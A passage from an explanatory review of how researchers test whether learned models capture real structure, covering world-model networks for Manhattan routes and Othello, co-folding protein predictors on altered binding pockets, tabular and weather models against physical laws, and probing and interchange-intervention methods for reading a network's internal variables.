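| Vafa and colleagues: next turn only | 0.50 | 74% |
| Teoh and colleagues: next turn only | 0.65 | 85% |
| Teoh and colleagues: several turns, predicted separately | 0.64 | 95% |
| Teoh and colleagues: several turns, predicted jointly | 0.32 | 87% |
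| Teoh and colleagues: next turn and next representation | 0.71 | 95% |

The ordinary method accounts for much of the improvement. Teoh and colleagues made six passes through the data instead of the original study's one, because they found that performance had not levelled off after a single pass. Their network had the same number of layers as the original but only 88 million parameters, about a seventeenth as many. They also made the test easier by using only destinations reachable within 50 turns, instead of the original 100, which may explain some of the rise from 0.50 to 0.65.

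The results also weaken the link between compression and the ability to handle detours. Vafa and colleagues had noted that networks with better scores on their measures handled detours better. But in the new study, the network that predicted several turns jointly had by far the worst compression and still handled detours slightly better than the ordinary network. Predicting several turns separately greatly improved detour handling and left compression almost unchanged. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) reports that predicting several turns ahead improved both in 12-layer networks trained for 30 passes through the data, so the effect on compression may depend on other details of the training.

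Another reply, *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026), examined the internal workings of the random-route network and found a "highly faithful internal map" of Manhattan. On this account, the network represented the streets accurately but sometimes lost track of its position. A driver with a perfect map can take wrong turns for the same reason, and a map drawn from the driver's journeys would look just as confused. Losing its place would also explain how the network could treat two routes to the same corner differently. The original study's comparison with random mistakes does not rule this out, because the inserted mistakes were unrelated to one another, while a network that loses its place will make related errors.

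### A limit of prediction or of training choices

The Othello network trained on synthetic games is the simplest evidence that a network can learn the rules just by learning to predict the next move. It scored 0.98 on compression, while a network trained on championship games with the same task scored 0.00, so the difference came from the data. Random games and random routes include strange situations that experts avoid, and a network has to learn the rules to predict what happens in them.

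A theoretical limit on learning from examples does not explain these failures. Balogh and Jelasity cite a 1967 result that, in general, no method can learn exactly which sequences are valid from valid examples alone. However, a 2024 result shows that, under reasonable assumptions, a method can still learn to produce only valid sequences. Balogh and Jelasity's chess networks did not meet this weaker goal, although larger datasets reliably made them harder to defeat.

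A network can score well on held-out data without representing the state clearly. *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) trained transformers and recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time, on random walks across a grid. Both predicted as well as possible, but only the transformers formed a distinct representation of the walker's situation. The difference here came from the choice of architecture, and held-out scores could not have revealed it.

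For a single planet around a known sun, the ellipse and the planet's place on it determine its future as completely as its position and velocity do. No amount of data on undisturbed orbits would show that either description of the state is wrong, just as data up to x = 1 cannot distinguish x² from a curve that follows x² to that point and then goes flat.

The two descriptions lead to different predictions only if something disturbs the planet. If a passing star gave the planet a sudden push, a network that uses only the last two positions could soon follow the new path, while one that fits an ellipse to the last 100 would predict wrongly until the old positions dropped out of its history. Liu and colleagues expect networks that represent forces to predict better in unfamiliar situations like this, but they did not test it.

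## Testing scientific models with physically altered cases

Where a physical law is well established, a tester can alter a case that a model gets right, work out from the law how the result should change, and see whether the prediction changes to match. For example, Newton's law gives the effect a passing star would have on a planet's path, so a tester doesn't have to wait for one to pass. Similarly, making a pendulum four times as long doubles the time of each swing, so a tester can check a model fitted to records of short pendulums against this rule without building a long one.

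The method needs no new measurements, but the tester must be confident of the correct answer for the altered case. The pendulum rule is reliable as long as air resistance and the weight of the string are negligible. In a more complicated system, an alteration may remove one cause of the original result and leave another in place, so the result may not change. The model must also predict the original case correctly, because a wrong prediction that stays the same after the alteration is weak evidence.

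### Taking away the reason to bind

A protein is a chain of amino acids folded into a particular shape. Amino acids share the same backbone, but each has one of about twenty side chains, which vary in size, electric charge and attraction to water. Many drugs are small molecules that work by fitting into a pocket in a protein, where the side chains help hold them in place. Co-folding models use the protein's amino acid sequence and the small molecule's chemical structure to predict the protein's shape and the molecule's position together.

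The usual measure of error is the root-mean-square distance between the predicted and true positions of the molecule's atoms. Chemists count a prediction as correct if this distance is below 2 ångströms (Å). An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, roughly the width of a hydrogen atom. The co-folding model AlphaFold3 was correct for about 81% of a standard benchmark, while the best earlier result was 38%.

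Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025), in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, tested AlphaFold3 and three similar models (RoseTTAFold All-Atom, Chai-1 and Boltz-1). Their main case was CDK2, a human protein that binds ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells. Positively charged side chains in the protein's binding pocket attract ATP's tail of negatively charged phosphate groups. In the unaltered protein, AlphaFold3 placed ATP with an error of 0.2 Å, while RoseTTAFold All-Atom, the least accurate of the four, had an error of 2.2 Å.

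The researchers then replaced all 11 amino acids whose side chains touch ATP. In one version they used glycine, whose side chain is a single hydrogen atom, so the pocket lost its positive charges and almost everything else that had held ATP. In another they used phenylalanine, which fills the pocket with bulky, water-repelling rings. In a third they swapped each amino acid for one very different in size and polarity. They also altered ATP, replacing its phosphates with one, two or three positively charged groups, which the pocket should repel.

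To check their expectations, they simulated the forces between the atoms and recorded how much of the time the molecule spent in its pocket.

| Alteration | Time bound in simulation | What the models predicted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | All four put ATP in the pocket |
| Pocket changed to glycine | 42% | All four kept ATP in nearly the same position |
| Pocket changed to phenylalanine | 0% | RoseTTAFold All-Atom and Chai-1 kept ATP in the pocket; the other two moved it, but not far |
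| Pocket changed to dissimilar amino acids | 0% | All four kept ATP in the pocket |
| Phosphates changed to three positive groups | 0% | AlphaFold3 and Boltz-1 moved the molecule partly out; the other two hardly moved it |

The clearest failures are those where the simulation left no chance of binding. Several of these predictions had overlapping atoms, which is physically impossible. But Boltz-1 and Chai-1 showed some signs of a sensible response to the change to dissimilar amino acids, lining up part of ATP with one of the new side chains in a chemically favourable way.

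The glycine result is weaker evidence. ATP still spent 42% of the time in that pocket, because it could bind to the protein's backbone and nothing blocked its way in. The alteration removed most, but not all, of what makes ATP bind there, so a model that left ATP in place was not clearly wrong.

The simulations also change how we should read the test on glucose dehydrogenase, an enzyme that holds the sugar glucose largely through hydrogen bonds. Masters and colleagues added methyl groups to the glucose one at a time, which removes those bonds and makes the molecule bulkier. After the first methyl group, Chai-1 moved the sugar out of the pocket completely, while the other three models hardly moved it. In the simulation, glucose with one methyl group stayed bound 81% of the time, compared with 91% for ordinary glucose, so the other three models were closer to the truth, although Masters and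 colleagues credit Chai-1 with responding as expected. The time the sugar stayed bound fell to 6% with two methyl groups and to zero with three. As more methyl groups were added, AlphaFold3 and RoseTTAFold All-Atom gradually moved the sugar out of the pocket, but Boltz-1 kept even the fully altered sugar close to its original position.

The models may have memorised ATP bound to CDK2, which was in their training data. The researchers therefore repeated the three pocket alterations on a structure that none of the models had been trained on, the protein MEK1 with a drug-like inhibitor in its pocket. RoseTTAFold All-Atom misplaced the inhibitor even in the unaltered protein, so its results are not very informative. The other three models placed it correctly in the unaltered protein and predicted almost the same position after every alteration. They cannot have memorised this structure, but they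 may have relied on related ones.

Masters and colleagues also tested AlphaFold3 alone on altered versions of 285 complexes from a standard test set. Among its high-confidence predictions, AlphaFold3 placed the molecule correctly in 78% of the unaltered proteins. In the altered proteins, it still placed the molecule in the old position 42% to 52% of the time, depending on the alteration.

The models' inputs may explain much of this. Besides the protein's sequence, most co-folding models receive an alignment of related sequences and the known structures of similar proteins. A database search with the altered sequence will probably return the same relatives as before, so most of the input still describes a protein that binds the molecule. The output format is another obstacle because it has no direct way to indicate that the molecule doesn't bind. A co-folding model always returns a position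 for every atom, although it can place the molecule elsewhere on the protein or assign low confidence to the result.

### Changing up to 70% of a protein

In *Adversarial Sequence Mutations in AlphaFold and ESMFold Reveal Nonphysical Structural Invariance*, Feldman, Brogi and Skolnick (2026) altered whole proteins instead of pockets. They took 200 proteins released after AlphaFold3's training data ended, half of them without a close relative in those data. They replaced 5%, 10%, 20%, 40% and 70% of the amino acids with ones chosen to be as disruptive as possible, such as a large polar one in place of a small water-repelling one. They compared shapes using the TM-score, which is 1 for identical structures. A score of at least 0.5 usually means two structures have the same overall fold.

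AlphaFold3 still predicted the original fold, on average, for single-chain proteins with 40% of their amino acids replaced. Its predictions collapsed only at 70%. Deleting 10% of the amino acids also left the predicted fold of most single-chain proteins unchanged. Results were much the same for proteins with and without relatives in the training data. Predicted contacts between chains were far more sensitive. With 20% of the amino acids replaced, about half of these contacts no longer matched the original prediction.

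ESMFold, which uses a single sequence and no alignment, responded to much smaller alterations than AlphaFold3 did. Its predictions changed sharply when between 20% and 40% of the amino acids were replaced. For one protein with 40% replaced, the TM-score between the altered and original predictions was 0.75 for AlphaFold3 and 0.29 for ESMFold. This fits the suggestion that the alignment keeps AlphaFold3's prediction stable, although the two models also differ in their training.

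AlphaFold3's confidence fell slowly as more amino acids were replaced. Its score averaged 0.73 with 5% replaced and 0.62 with 20%, still above the usual threshold of 0.6 for high confidence. Deletions lowered the average more, from 0.76 with 1% deleted to 0.48 with 10%.

For single-chain proteins, confidence was higher when the training data contained a protein of similar shape, with a correlation of 0.39. How closely that protein's sequence matched made almost no difference. Feldman and colleagues conclude that the confidence score partly measures familiarity. Higher confidence on familiar shapes may be partly justified, because a model may well be more accurate on them. They also report that AlphaFold3 identified the best of its five candidate structures only about 25% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. A wrong choice usually lowered the TM-score only slightly, by 0.01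 on average, though some errors were much larger.

Nobody has measured the real structures of these altered proteins. Natural proteins can keep the same fold even when most of their amino acids differ, but evolution has weeded out the changes that would break it. Feldman and colleagues deliberately picked changes that should break it. Most of the altered proteins would probably lose their shape, but this is a judgement based on what usually happens and does not follow strictly from a law. There is also no evidence that the shapes ESMFold predicted for them were right.

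The researchers also tried 15 proteins that can switch between folds and concentrated the changes in regions that experiments have linked to the switch. AlphaFold3 again mostly predicted the original fold. This result is somewhat stronger evidence because these proteins are known to change shape, but the particular replacements were still untested.

*Towards Accurate Prediction of Mutation-Induced Changes in Protein Structure* (Liu, Calabrese and O'Hern, 2026) compares the measured structures of 6,967 pairs, each made up of a natural protein and a version with one amino acid changed. Most changes altered the structure around them by no more than the variation between repeated measurements of the same protein. A model that predicts almost no structural change when one amino acid is changed is therefore usually right.

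AlphaFold3 did worse on the exceptions, where the real change was large. The correlation between its predicted change and the measured one was about 0.55 over all pairs but only about 0.2 for these. The drop suggests a real weakness in AlphaFold3. Narrowing the range of the data can lower a correlation by itself, but the change in how much of the protein's surface is exposed to water had a correlation of about 0.6 with the structural change, and this did not drop for large changes. The water-exposure measure can't replace AlphaFold3, however, because calculating it requires already knowing the altered structure.

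### New molecules for a familiar protein

Chemists usually work with a natural protein and a long series of new molecules that might fit it, rather than a pocket filled with phenylalanine. In *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes*, Kim, Correy and colleagues (2026) tested co-folding models on this task. They had measured how 551 molecules bind to Mac1, part of a protein from the virus that causes COVID-19, but had not yet published the structures. Of these structures, 489 were clear enough to compare with predictions.

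AlphaFold3 and Chai-1 placed about 70% of the molecules within 2 Å, and Boltz-2, the successor to Boltz-1, placed 53%. DOCK3.7, a conventional docking program that searches for physically favourable positions, placed 40%. AlphaFold3 was about as accurate for molecules unlike those in its training data as for similar ones. When one of its correct predictions was compared with an incorrect one, the correct prediction had the higher confidence score about 76% of the time. However, the protein itself was not new to the models, since as many as 326 of the team's earlier molecules for Mac1 were in public databases before the models' training data ended.

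AlphaFold3 was much worse at predicting how the protein moves to accommodate a molecule. In 20 structures, a loop of the protein had swung open by about 8 Å, and AlphaFold3 predicted none of these openings. It found four of the 19 cases in which the protein's backbone had twisted, and predicted eight twists that were not there. Yet it often placed the molecule correctly when it had the protein's shape wrong. Kim and colleagues say this supports the view that co-folding models learn patterns of interaction rather than the underlying physics.

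A model may be able to produce a shape that doesn't appear in a few predictions. A shape with probability p appears about once in every 1/p ordinary predictions. In *What Do Co-Folding Models Learn?*, Hasyim (2026) developed a way to find such rare shapes in Boltz-2 and estimate their probabilities. Boltz-2 produced physically reasonable shape changes, but it favoured shapes resembling the crystal structures in its training data. Hasyim concludes that the model has learned some physics and memorised some structures.

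The Mac1 results show that a model can fail altered cases and still be useful to chemists, at least when they already know that a molecule binds and want to know where it sits. The altered cases instead tested whether the molecule would bind at all. Kim and colleagues examined that too, using three earlier drug searches in which chemists had made and tested hundreds of molecules. The table shows how often a randomly chosen binder scored better than a randomly chosen non-binder, where guessing would give 50%.

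| Target protein | Molecules tested | DOCK3.7 score | AlphaFold3 confidence | Boltz-2 predicted potency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ₂ receptor | 506 | 78.8% | 56.1% | 83.8% |
| Dopamine D4 receptor | 541 | about 71% | 46.4% | about 71% |
| AmpC β-lactamase | 1,293 | 76.5% | 60.5% | 68.1% |

AlphaFold3's confidence was little better than guessing on two of the targets and slightly worse on the third. The altered pockets would lead us to expect this, since AlphaFold3 often put a molecule in a pocket that could not hold it. But not every use of co-folding has this weakness. Boltz-2's separate component for predicting how strongly a molecule binds did as well as docking or better on two of the three targets. The comparison was also somewhat unfair to co-folding because docking had helped to choose the molecules.

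A chemist who wants to see how a known binder sits in Mac1 therefore has good reason to use AlphaFold3. There is less reason to use it to study how a mutation makes a virus resistant to a drug, because that question is closer to the ones the models got wrong. A single mutation is a far smaller change than replacing 11 amino acids, but researchers are often interested in single mutations that have a large effect.

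### Tables generated from physical laws

Equations allow more exact tests than proteins do, because the tester can calculate the right answer for any input. Tenachi, Hezaveh and colleagues (2026), in *Do Tabular Foundation Models Know Physics?*, generated tables of data from 316 physical equations. They used the tables to test four tabular foundation models, which are networks that fill in the missing entries of a new table without further training. For comparison, they fitted six conventional models to each table.

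When the test rows came from the same range as the known rows, the tabular models were generally the most accurate, even after the researchers tuned the competing methods. TabPFN-3, the best of them, lost only to the Gaussian process, a well-established statistical method, and only on the largest tables when TabPFN-3 ran at its lowest-compute setting. The researchers found no sign that the models had seen these equations in training, although their check could have missed a small effect.

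The advantage shrank when the test rows came from outside the original range. In one example, a weight bounced on a spring, with each bounce smaller than the last. The models were given 200 exact measurements of its position between times 0 and 2 and had to predict its position up to time 6. All four reproduced the bouncing where they had data, but their predictions flattened out within about half a bounce after the data ended. The predictions of TabPFN-3 and another model, TabICLv2, did settle near the point where the weight would come to rest.

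TabICLv2's predictions also contained faint ripples. To test whether these followed the real motion, the researchers shifted the true curve in time and compared the fit at 201 positions. The correct position ranked 98th, so the ripples did not predict when the weight would be up or down.

Many curves pass through the same 200 points, so flattening out is consistent with the data. But it does show that training had not led the models to continue a regular motion, as someone familiar with springs would expect.

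Another useful alteration is to remove the noise from a table. A model's stated uncertainty should then shrink along with its errors, so that an 80% interval still contains the true value 80% of the time. With 10% noise, the intervals were about right. Without noise, the two TabPFN models' intervals contained the true value nearly every time once the table had 200 rows, so they were much too wide. TabPFN-3 was trained on artificial tables in which every variable was noisy, which may partly explain this. But TabICLv2 was also trained on noisy artificial tables and was only mildly affected.

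The last test concerned units, which alone give the pendulum rule up to a constant. If the time of a swing, T, depends only on the pendulum's length L, the strength of gravity g and the mass of the weight, it must be a constant times √(L/g), because no other combination of the three has units of time. Mass therefore can't matter, and one measurement gives the constant. Buckingham's theorem generalises this. A law with n variables, whose units involve k independent dimensions such as length and time, reduces to a relationship among n − k combinations without units. For the pendulum, n is 4 and k is 3, which leaves one combination, gT²/L.

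A model that exploited this structure would do well whenever a law reduces to a few combinations, even if the table has many columns. Tenachi and colleagues found, however, that the errors depended mainly on the number of columns. TabPFN-3 had its largest lead on 26 equations that units determine up to a constant, like the pendulum's, but these equations are probably easier anyway because their form is simple. The models receive only numbers, so the test shows that they don't infer this structure from numbers alone. They might still use units if a table supplied them.

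Larger networks that forecast how physical systems change over space and time also perform unevenly. *Do Physics Foundation Models Learn Generalizable Physics?* (2026) tested five designs under 25 conditions. How well they generalised depended on the physical system, the time scale and the starting conditions. Better training data only partly solved the problem.

### Disturbing the weather

Some of the best results on altered cases come from weather models trained on about 40 years of reconstructed past weather. Hakim and Masanam (2023), in *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model*, tested an early one, Pangu-Weather, on four situations unlike its training data. In each, they added a single disturbance to an average, unchanging atmosphere.

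Away from the equator, the wind around an area of low pressure tends towards the speed at which the effect of the Earth's rotation balances the pressure difference. When Hakim and Masanam created an area of low pressure without wind, the model produced the wind and came close to this balance in about six hours. Steady heating in the tropics set off the waves that theory predicts. A small area of low pressure in the subtropics grew into an Atlantic hurricane if it was deeper than about 5 hectopascals, but not if the air started completely dry. Hurricanes get their energy from moisture, and the real atmosphere is never completely dry, so the model could not have copied the dry-air result from past weather.

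Later tests have had more mixed results. *Results from Idealized Testing of Machine Learning Atmosphere Models* (2026) repeated and extended the experiments with several popular models. In all of them, the wind moved towards the expected balance, but most also produced physically unrealistic features in tests of how waves grow.

Climate questions often require a model to predict conditions further from its training data. In *Hierarchical Testing of a Hybrid Machine Learning-Physics Global Atmosphere Model*, Chen, Leung and colleagues (2026) tested NeuralGCM, which combines conventional equations of motion with learned components. They raised sea temperatures everywhere by up to 4°C, whereas natural year-to-year variation rarely exceeds 2°C in most places. Average temperature and rainfall responded much as they do in conventional climate models, but warming high in the atmosphere differed.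 The built-in equations probably explain some of the good results. Henn, Bretherton and colleagues (2026) compared AI climate models in *AIMIP Phase 1*. The models simulated the historical climate about as well as a conventional one, but their predictions diverged in tests outside the training data.

*An AI-Based OSSE Framework to Evaluate Learned Physical Consistency*, from November 2026, describes the newest test of this kind, which covered four models. The researchers let each model run for 30 days, until its forecast matched the real weather no better than chance. For the next 30 days, they replaced its temperatures, but not its winds, with the real ones every six hours. Temperature patterns shape pressure patterns, which shape the winds, so the model's winds should have moved towards the real ones. In a separate run, they inserted the real winds instead.

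The overall score for the effect on variables the researchers had not replaced was 52% for Prithvi WxC, 46% for Aurora, 43% for FourCastNet and 21% for GraphCast. The comparison is slightly uneven because the researchers used a different record of past weather for Prithvi WxC and left out temperatures at the top 11 of GraphCast's 37 atmospheric levels, since GraphCast became unstable when it received all of them. The inserted values came from real weather, so the test is closer to the training data than a test with a hurricane in dry air would be.

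Most AI weather models fail a test of the butterfly effect. In physics-based models, even tiny disturbances grow by orders of magnitude within a day or two, which limits how far ahead anyone can forecast, however exact the starting measurements. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that such disturbances usually grow much more slowly in AI models. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) reports a similar failure in four recent models.

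Hassanzadeh and colleagues also trained a network to predict past weather from present weather. Running a physics-based model backwards fails quickly, because processes such as friction smooth out differences, and reversing them makes small errors grow rapidly. The network still made useful predictions 6.5 days into the past, while a matching forecast network made them 9.1 days into the future.

They trace both failures to training data that leave out small, fast changes in the atmosphere. Pangu-Weather comes in versions that move forward 24, 6, 3 or 1 hours at a time. The one-hour version, whose training data keep more of the fast changes, came closest to reproducing the butterfly effect, but its forecasts were useful for only 2.0 days, compared with 9.3 days for the 24-hour version. It also takes 24 times as many steps, and each can add error. But in a simplified mathematical model of the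 atmosphere, networks trained on complete data also behaved more physically and forecast less accurately than those trained on coarser data.

The 24-hour version is clearly the better choice for forecasting next week's weather, but it would be a poor guide to how far ahead weather could ever be forecast, because the small disturbances that set this limit hardly grow in it.

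## Examining and changing the internal representation

A tester who changes a model's input, such as a protein or the state of an atmosphere, sees only the output. Someone with access to the model's internals can also read the intermediate numbers it computes and change them while it runs. Working out what those numbers mean is hard, even in a small statistical model whose builder has named each one.

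### A variable called "utility"

Economists often explain purchases with a latent variable, a quantity that appears in the model but not in the data. Facts x about the shopper and the goods determine the utility z the shopper would get from each good, and these utilities determine the purchase y. Fitting adjusts the parameters until the model predicts y well from x. Since nobody observes z, its values depend entirely on the fit.

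In Steinhardt's example of the economist and the cold drinks, x leaves out the temperature. Suppose people prefer a cold drink to a hot one by 2 units of utility on warm days, and the hot drink by 2 units on cool days. If the preference for a cold drink is d, the chance of buying one is 1/(1 + e^(−d)), so people buy cold drinks 88% of the time on warm days and 12% of the time on cool days. If half the days are warm, the overall figure is 50%, and a model without temperature will fit d = 0, which wrongly suggests that people are indifferent. The model would still predict 50% in a heatwave.

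In this example the model has moved the utilities closer together, so chance decides the purchase. Steinhardt writes that the model could also become less certain about people's utilities, or attribute the effect of temperature to something that happens to correlate with it. If x recorded whether the shopper also bought sunscreen, the model might conclude that people who buy sunscreen have a lasting taste for cold drinks. Steinhardt expects a mixture of all three effects in practice. Despite its name, the "utility" z may not be the shopper's actual utility, and people's preferences may not even fit a utility function.

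For each input, a neural network computes thousands of unlabelled intermediate values, called activations, and investigators have to guess which of them, if any, correspond to something they recognise. Freeborn argues that the correspondence is often poor, even in networks that have learned real regularities.

### What a successful probe shows

A probe tests such a guess. To find out whether a network's activations contain the state of a square on a game board, researchers record the activations for many games, label each record with the true state, and fit a small model, the probe, to predict the label from the activations. The simplest kind, a linear probe, computes one weighted sum of the activations for each possible label and picks the label with the highest sum. If a probe predicts well on held-out games, the activations contain the information.

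As with the force in the orbit network, this does not show that the network uses the information. Suppose a network adds three numbers, and one of its activations holds a copy of the first number that no later step uses. A probe could read the first number perfectly from this activation, but erasing the copy would not change the output.

The probe may also have learned to compute the answer itself instead of extracting it from the network. A flexible enough probe could learn to reconstruct a game board from any record of the moves. Jin and Rinard (2024), in *Latent Causal Probing*, note that on some tasks, probes trained on random labels have been about as accurate as probes trained on real labels. For this reason, researchers often use only linear probes, but a linear probe can miss information that the network represents in a more complicated form.

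Jin and Rinard propose a different control. They studied a language model trained on short programs that steer a robot around a grid. The training text showed the grid before and after each program, but none of the steps in between. They tested whether a probe could read those intermediate states from the model. For comparison, they fit a second probe to the states that the same programs would have produced if the commands had meant something else. If the alternative meanings are at least as easy for a probe to learn, but the first probe is more accurate, then some of its accuracy must come from what the language model learned. The first probe was more accurate, which is good evidence that the model represents the intermediate states, but this doesn't show whether the model uses them.

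### Swapping one number inside a network

To find out whether a network uses an activation, researchers change the activation and see what happens to the output. Suppose again that a network adds three numbers, and that we think one activation holds the sum of the first two. We run the network on 4, 5 and 6 and record the activation. Then we run it on 1, 2 and 3, but replace the activation with the value we recorded. If we are right, the network will now add 9 and 3, and the output will change from 6 to 12.

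An output of 12 would be weaker evidence than it seems, because the swap would also give 12 (1 + 11) if the activation held the sum of the last two numbers. Taking the replacement activation from a run on 4, 5 and 10 would distinguish the two explanations, since the output would then be 16 (1 + 15) if it held the last two numbers' sum.

| What the activation holds | Output after a swap from 4, 5, 6 | Output after a swap from 4, 5, 10 |
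|---|---|---|
| Nothing that the network uses | 6 | 6 |
| The first number | 9 | 9 |
| The sum of the first two | 12 | 12 |
| The sum of the last two | 12 | 16 |
| The sum of all three | 15 | 19 |

Researchers therefore make many swaps and report the share that come out as predicted, which they call interchange intervention accuracy:

share = (number of swaps whose output matches the prediction) / (number of swaps)

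If the numbers are random digits from 0 to 9 and the activation holds the sum of the last two, the account based on the first two will still be right by chance in about 7% of swaps, while the correct account will be right in all of them.

We are testing a small causal model in which the first two numbers determine a sum S, and S and the third number determine the output. The network is a much larger causal model, with every activation as a variable. The small model is a causal abstraction of the network if changing S in the small model always has the same effect on the output as changing the matching activation in the network. The share of successful swaps measures how closely the small model meets this condition.

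S may not correspond to a single activation. Suppose the network spreads S and the third number, z, over two activations, a = S + 2z and b = 2S − z, and outputs (3a + b)/5, which equals S + z. For the inputs 1, 2 and 3, a is 9 and b is 3. For 4, 5 and 6, a is 21 and b is 12. Putting S from the second set of inputs into the first should give 9 + 3 = 12. Swapping only a gives 13.2 and swapping only b gives 7.8, so neither activation alone represents S. But S contributes (S, 2S) to the pair (a, b). Changing that contribution from (3, 6) to (9, 18) and keeping z's contribution the same makes both activations 15, and the output is 12.

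*Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) uses a method that searches for such combinations automatically. It adjusts the combination until as many swaps as possible have the predicted result. The combination is therefore also fitted to data, and it can fail in the same ways as other fitted models.

### Changing the board inside an Othello network

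The best-known experiments of this kind come from Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022). In *Emergent World Representations*, they trained a small transformer to predict the next move in 20 million random games of Othello, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. This is the network that later scored 0.98 on compression. The move it ranked first was illegal 0.01% of the time. When they retrained it without any game that began with one of the opening moves, the error rate was still 0.02%, so it could not have been reproducing memorised games.

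They then probed for the state of each square (black, white or empty). Always guessing "empty" would be wrong 47% of the time. As a control, they also probed a network of the same design with random parameters. Linear probes did only slightly better on the trained network, where they were wrong at least 20% of the time, than on the random one, where they were wrong about 27% of the time. Nonlinear probes were wrong only 1.7% of the time at the trained network's best layer, compared with about 26% for the random network.

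To test whether the network used this board, Li and colleagues chose a disc and adjusted the activations until the probe's output for its square changed. They then compared the network's new predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting each illegal move predicted and each legal move missed as an error. The edit reduced the average from 2.68 errors per board to 0.12 on 1,000 boards that could occur in a game, and from 2.59 to 0.06 on 1,000 boards that no legal game could produce. The second result is especially good evidence that the network uses a representation of the board to predict moves, because those boards cannot have appeared in its training data.

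Li and colleagues had to edit five layers in turn, because after one layer is edited, later layers still use unedited information about the earlier moves. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) compares the layers to scratch paper on which the network gradually fills in the board while already using it. Reading the board from one layer may be enough to show that the network represents it, though controlling that representation can require edits to several layers.

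### Later readings of the same network

The successful probes were nonlinear, so they might have been computing the board state rather than reading it from the network. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that linear probes had failed because they were trained to predict the wrong variable. The network records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than whether it is black or white. Linear probes trained on player and opponent labels were right up to 99.6% of the time, compared with about 75% for black and white labels.

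The edits also became simpler, since adding a fixed list of numbers to the activations was enough to change a disc's owner (0.10 errors on average) or remove a disc (0.02). *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) considers the doubt about the probe resolved and draws the lesson that a model's variables may not be the ones we expect. A tester who had stopped at the linear probes for black and white would have concluded that the network contained no clear board.

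Nanda and colleagues found that in the second half of the game, the network often finishes predicting legal moves at an earlier layer than it finishes computing the full board. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarises the usual account, in which the order is the opposite and the network first updates its representation of the board, then uses it to choose legal moves. Editing this representation still worked in the positions where the order was reversed, with 0.11 errors on average. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the network also has shortcuts for the late game, when few squares are empty and most of them are legal moves. The edits show that the board representation is one cause of the predictions, but there may be others.

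The board can also be easier to compute than its central role might suggest. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that a linear probe could read it even from a single-layer network. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) describes research, including "OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics", that found individual components of the larger network that carry out pieces of the rules. After a move that captures discs, for example, one component becomes active and updates the board to flip them. An accurate board can therefore come from many local rules instead of one general procedure, and the edits do not show which of these produced it.

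A linear probe needs 192 separate directions, one for each combination of 64 squares and three states. In *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) replaced these with one set of numbers for the squares, another for the states, and a rule for combining them. This probe was 99% accurate with 43% fewer parameters. A version that described each square by its row and column also worked. Edits based on any of the three probes left almost no errors, but the researchers adjusted the strength of each edit separately for every test board, which makes it easier to succeed than with one fixed strength.

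These three descriptions are compatible, since the linear directions can be recovered from the more structured probes. But the edits worked equally well for all three, so the edits alone cannot show which is closest to how the network is organised.

In a wider argument about understanding, the AI researcher Andrew Ng cited these results to support the conclusion that "LLMs build world models". According to *Map Users and Mapmakers* (2026), the edits show that the network acquired a representation of the board that contributes to its predictions. They do not show that the trained network could discover the rules of a new game.

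### Predicting which answers will be wrong

If an internal account is right, it should help to predict what the model will do on new inputs. Huang and colleagues tested this with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a language model from 2024. They used five tasks:

- deciding whether a price lies between two limits
- identifying which of two people in a sentence is mentioned only once
- recalling facts about cities
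- answering multiple-choice exam questions
- refusing to answer questions about Harry Potter

The second task shows how their main method works. The model must complete "William and Elizabeth were working at the school. William decided to give a computer to", where the answer is Elizabeth. Earlier research had found that the model has an internal variable for whether the answer is the first or the second name. Huang and colleagues run the model on a new sentence, perhaps one with Chinese names, and insert the resulting value of this variable into runs on ordinary English sentences that the model gets right. If the value is "second", the output should change to the second name in each of those sentences. The more often it does, the higher the estimated probability that the model's answer to the new sentence is correct. This estimate doesn't require knowing the right answer to the new sentence.

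They compared this method with two others. One uses the probability that the model assigns to its own answer. The other is a probe at the end of the prompt, trained to tell correct answers from wrong ones. The score is the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing scores 0.50. On familiar inputs, the swaps had no clear advantage, and the probe did better on three of the five tasks. On the exam questions, for example, the probe scored 0.80 and the swaps 0.79.

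Huang and colleagues then changed the prompts in ways that should not matter but made the model less accurate. For each change, the table gives the best result from four versions of the probability method, which slightly favours that method.

| Task and change | Model's accuracy | Swaps | Answer probability | Probe at end of prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prices: different currency format | 96% → 91% | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
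| Prices: typing errors | 96% → 80% | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.84 |
| Names: different language | 98% → 83% | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.61 |
| Names: rephrased prompt | 98% → 71% | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.44 |
| Cities: different language | 90% → 86% | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| Cities: different examples | 90% → 78% | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.86 |
| Exams: different answer symbols | 65% → 60% | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Exams: distracting text | 65% → 55% | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.69 |
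| Harry Potter: longer prompt | 97% → 96% | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.83 |
| Harry Potter: rephrased prompt | 97% → 92% | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.65 |

The swaps did best on eight of the ten changes. The contrast was clearest in the names task, where the probe's score fell from 0.82 to 0.44, worse than guessing, when the researchers rephrased the prompt. The probe had learned to recognise something that went along with correct answers on the familiar prompts, as the barometer goes along with storms. The position variable remained useful when the wording changed because it is part of how the model gets the answer.

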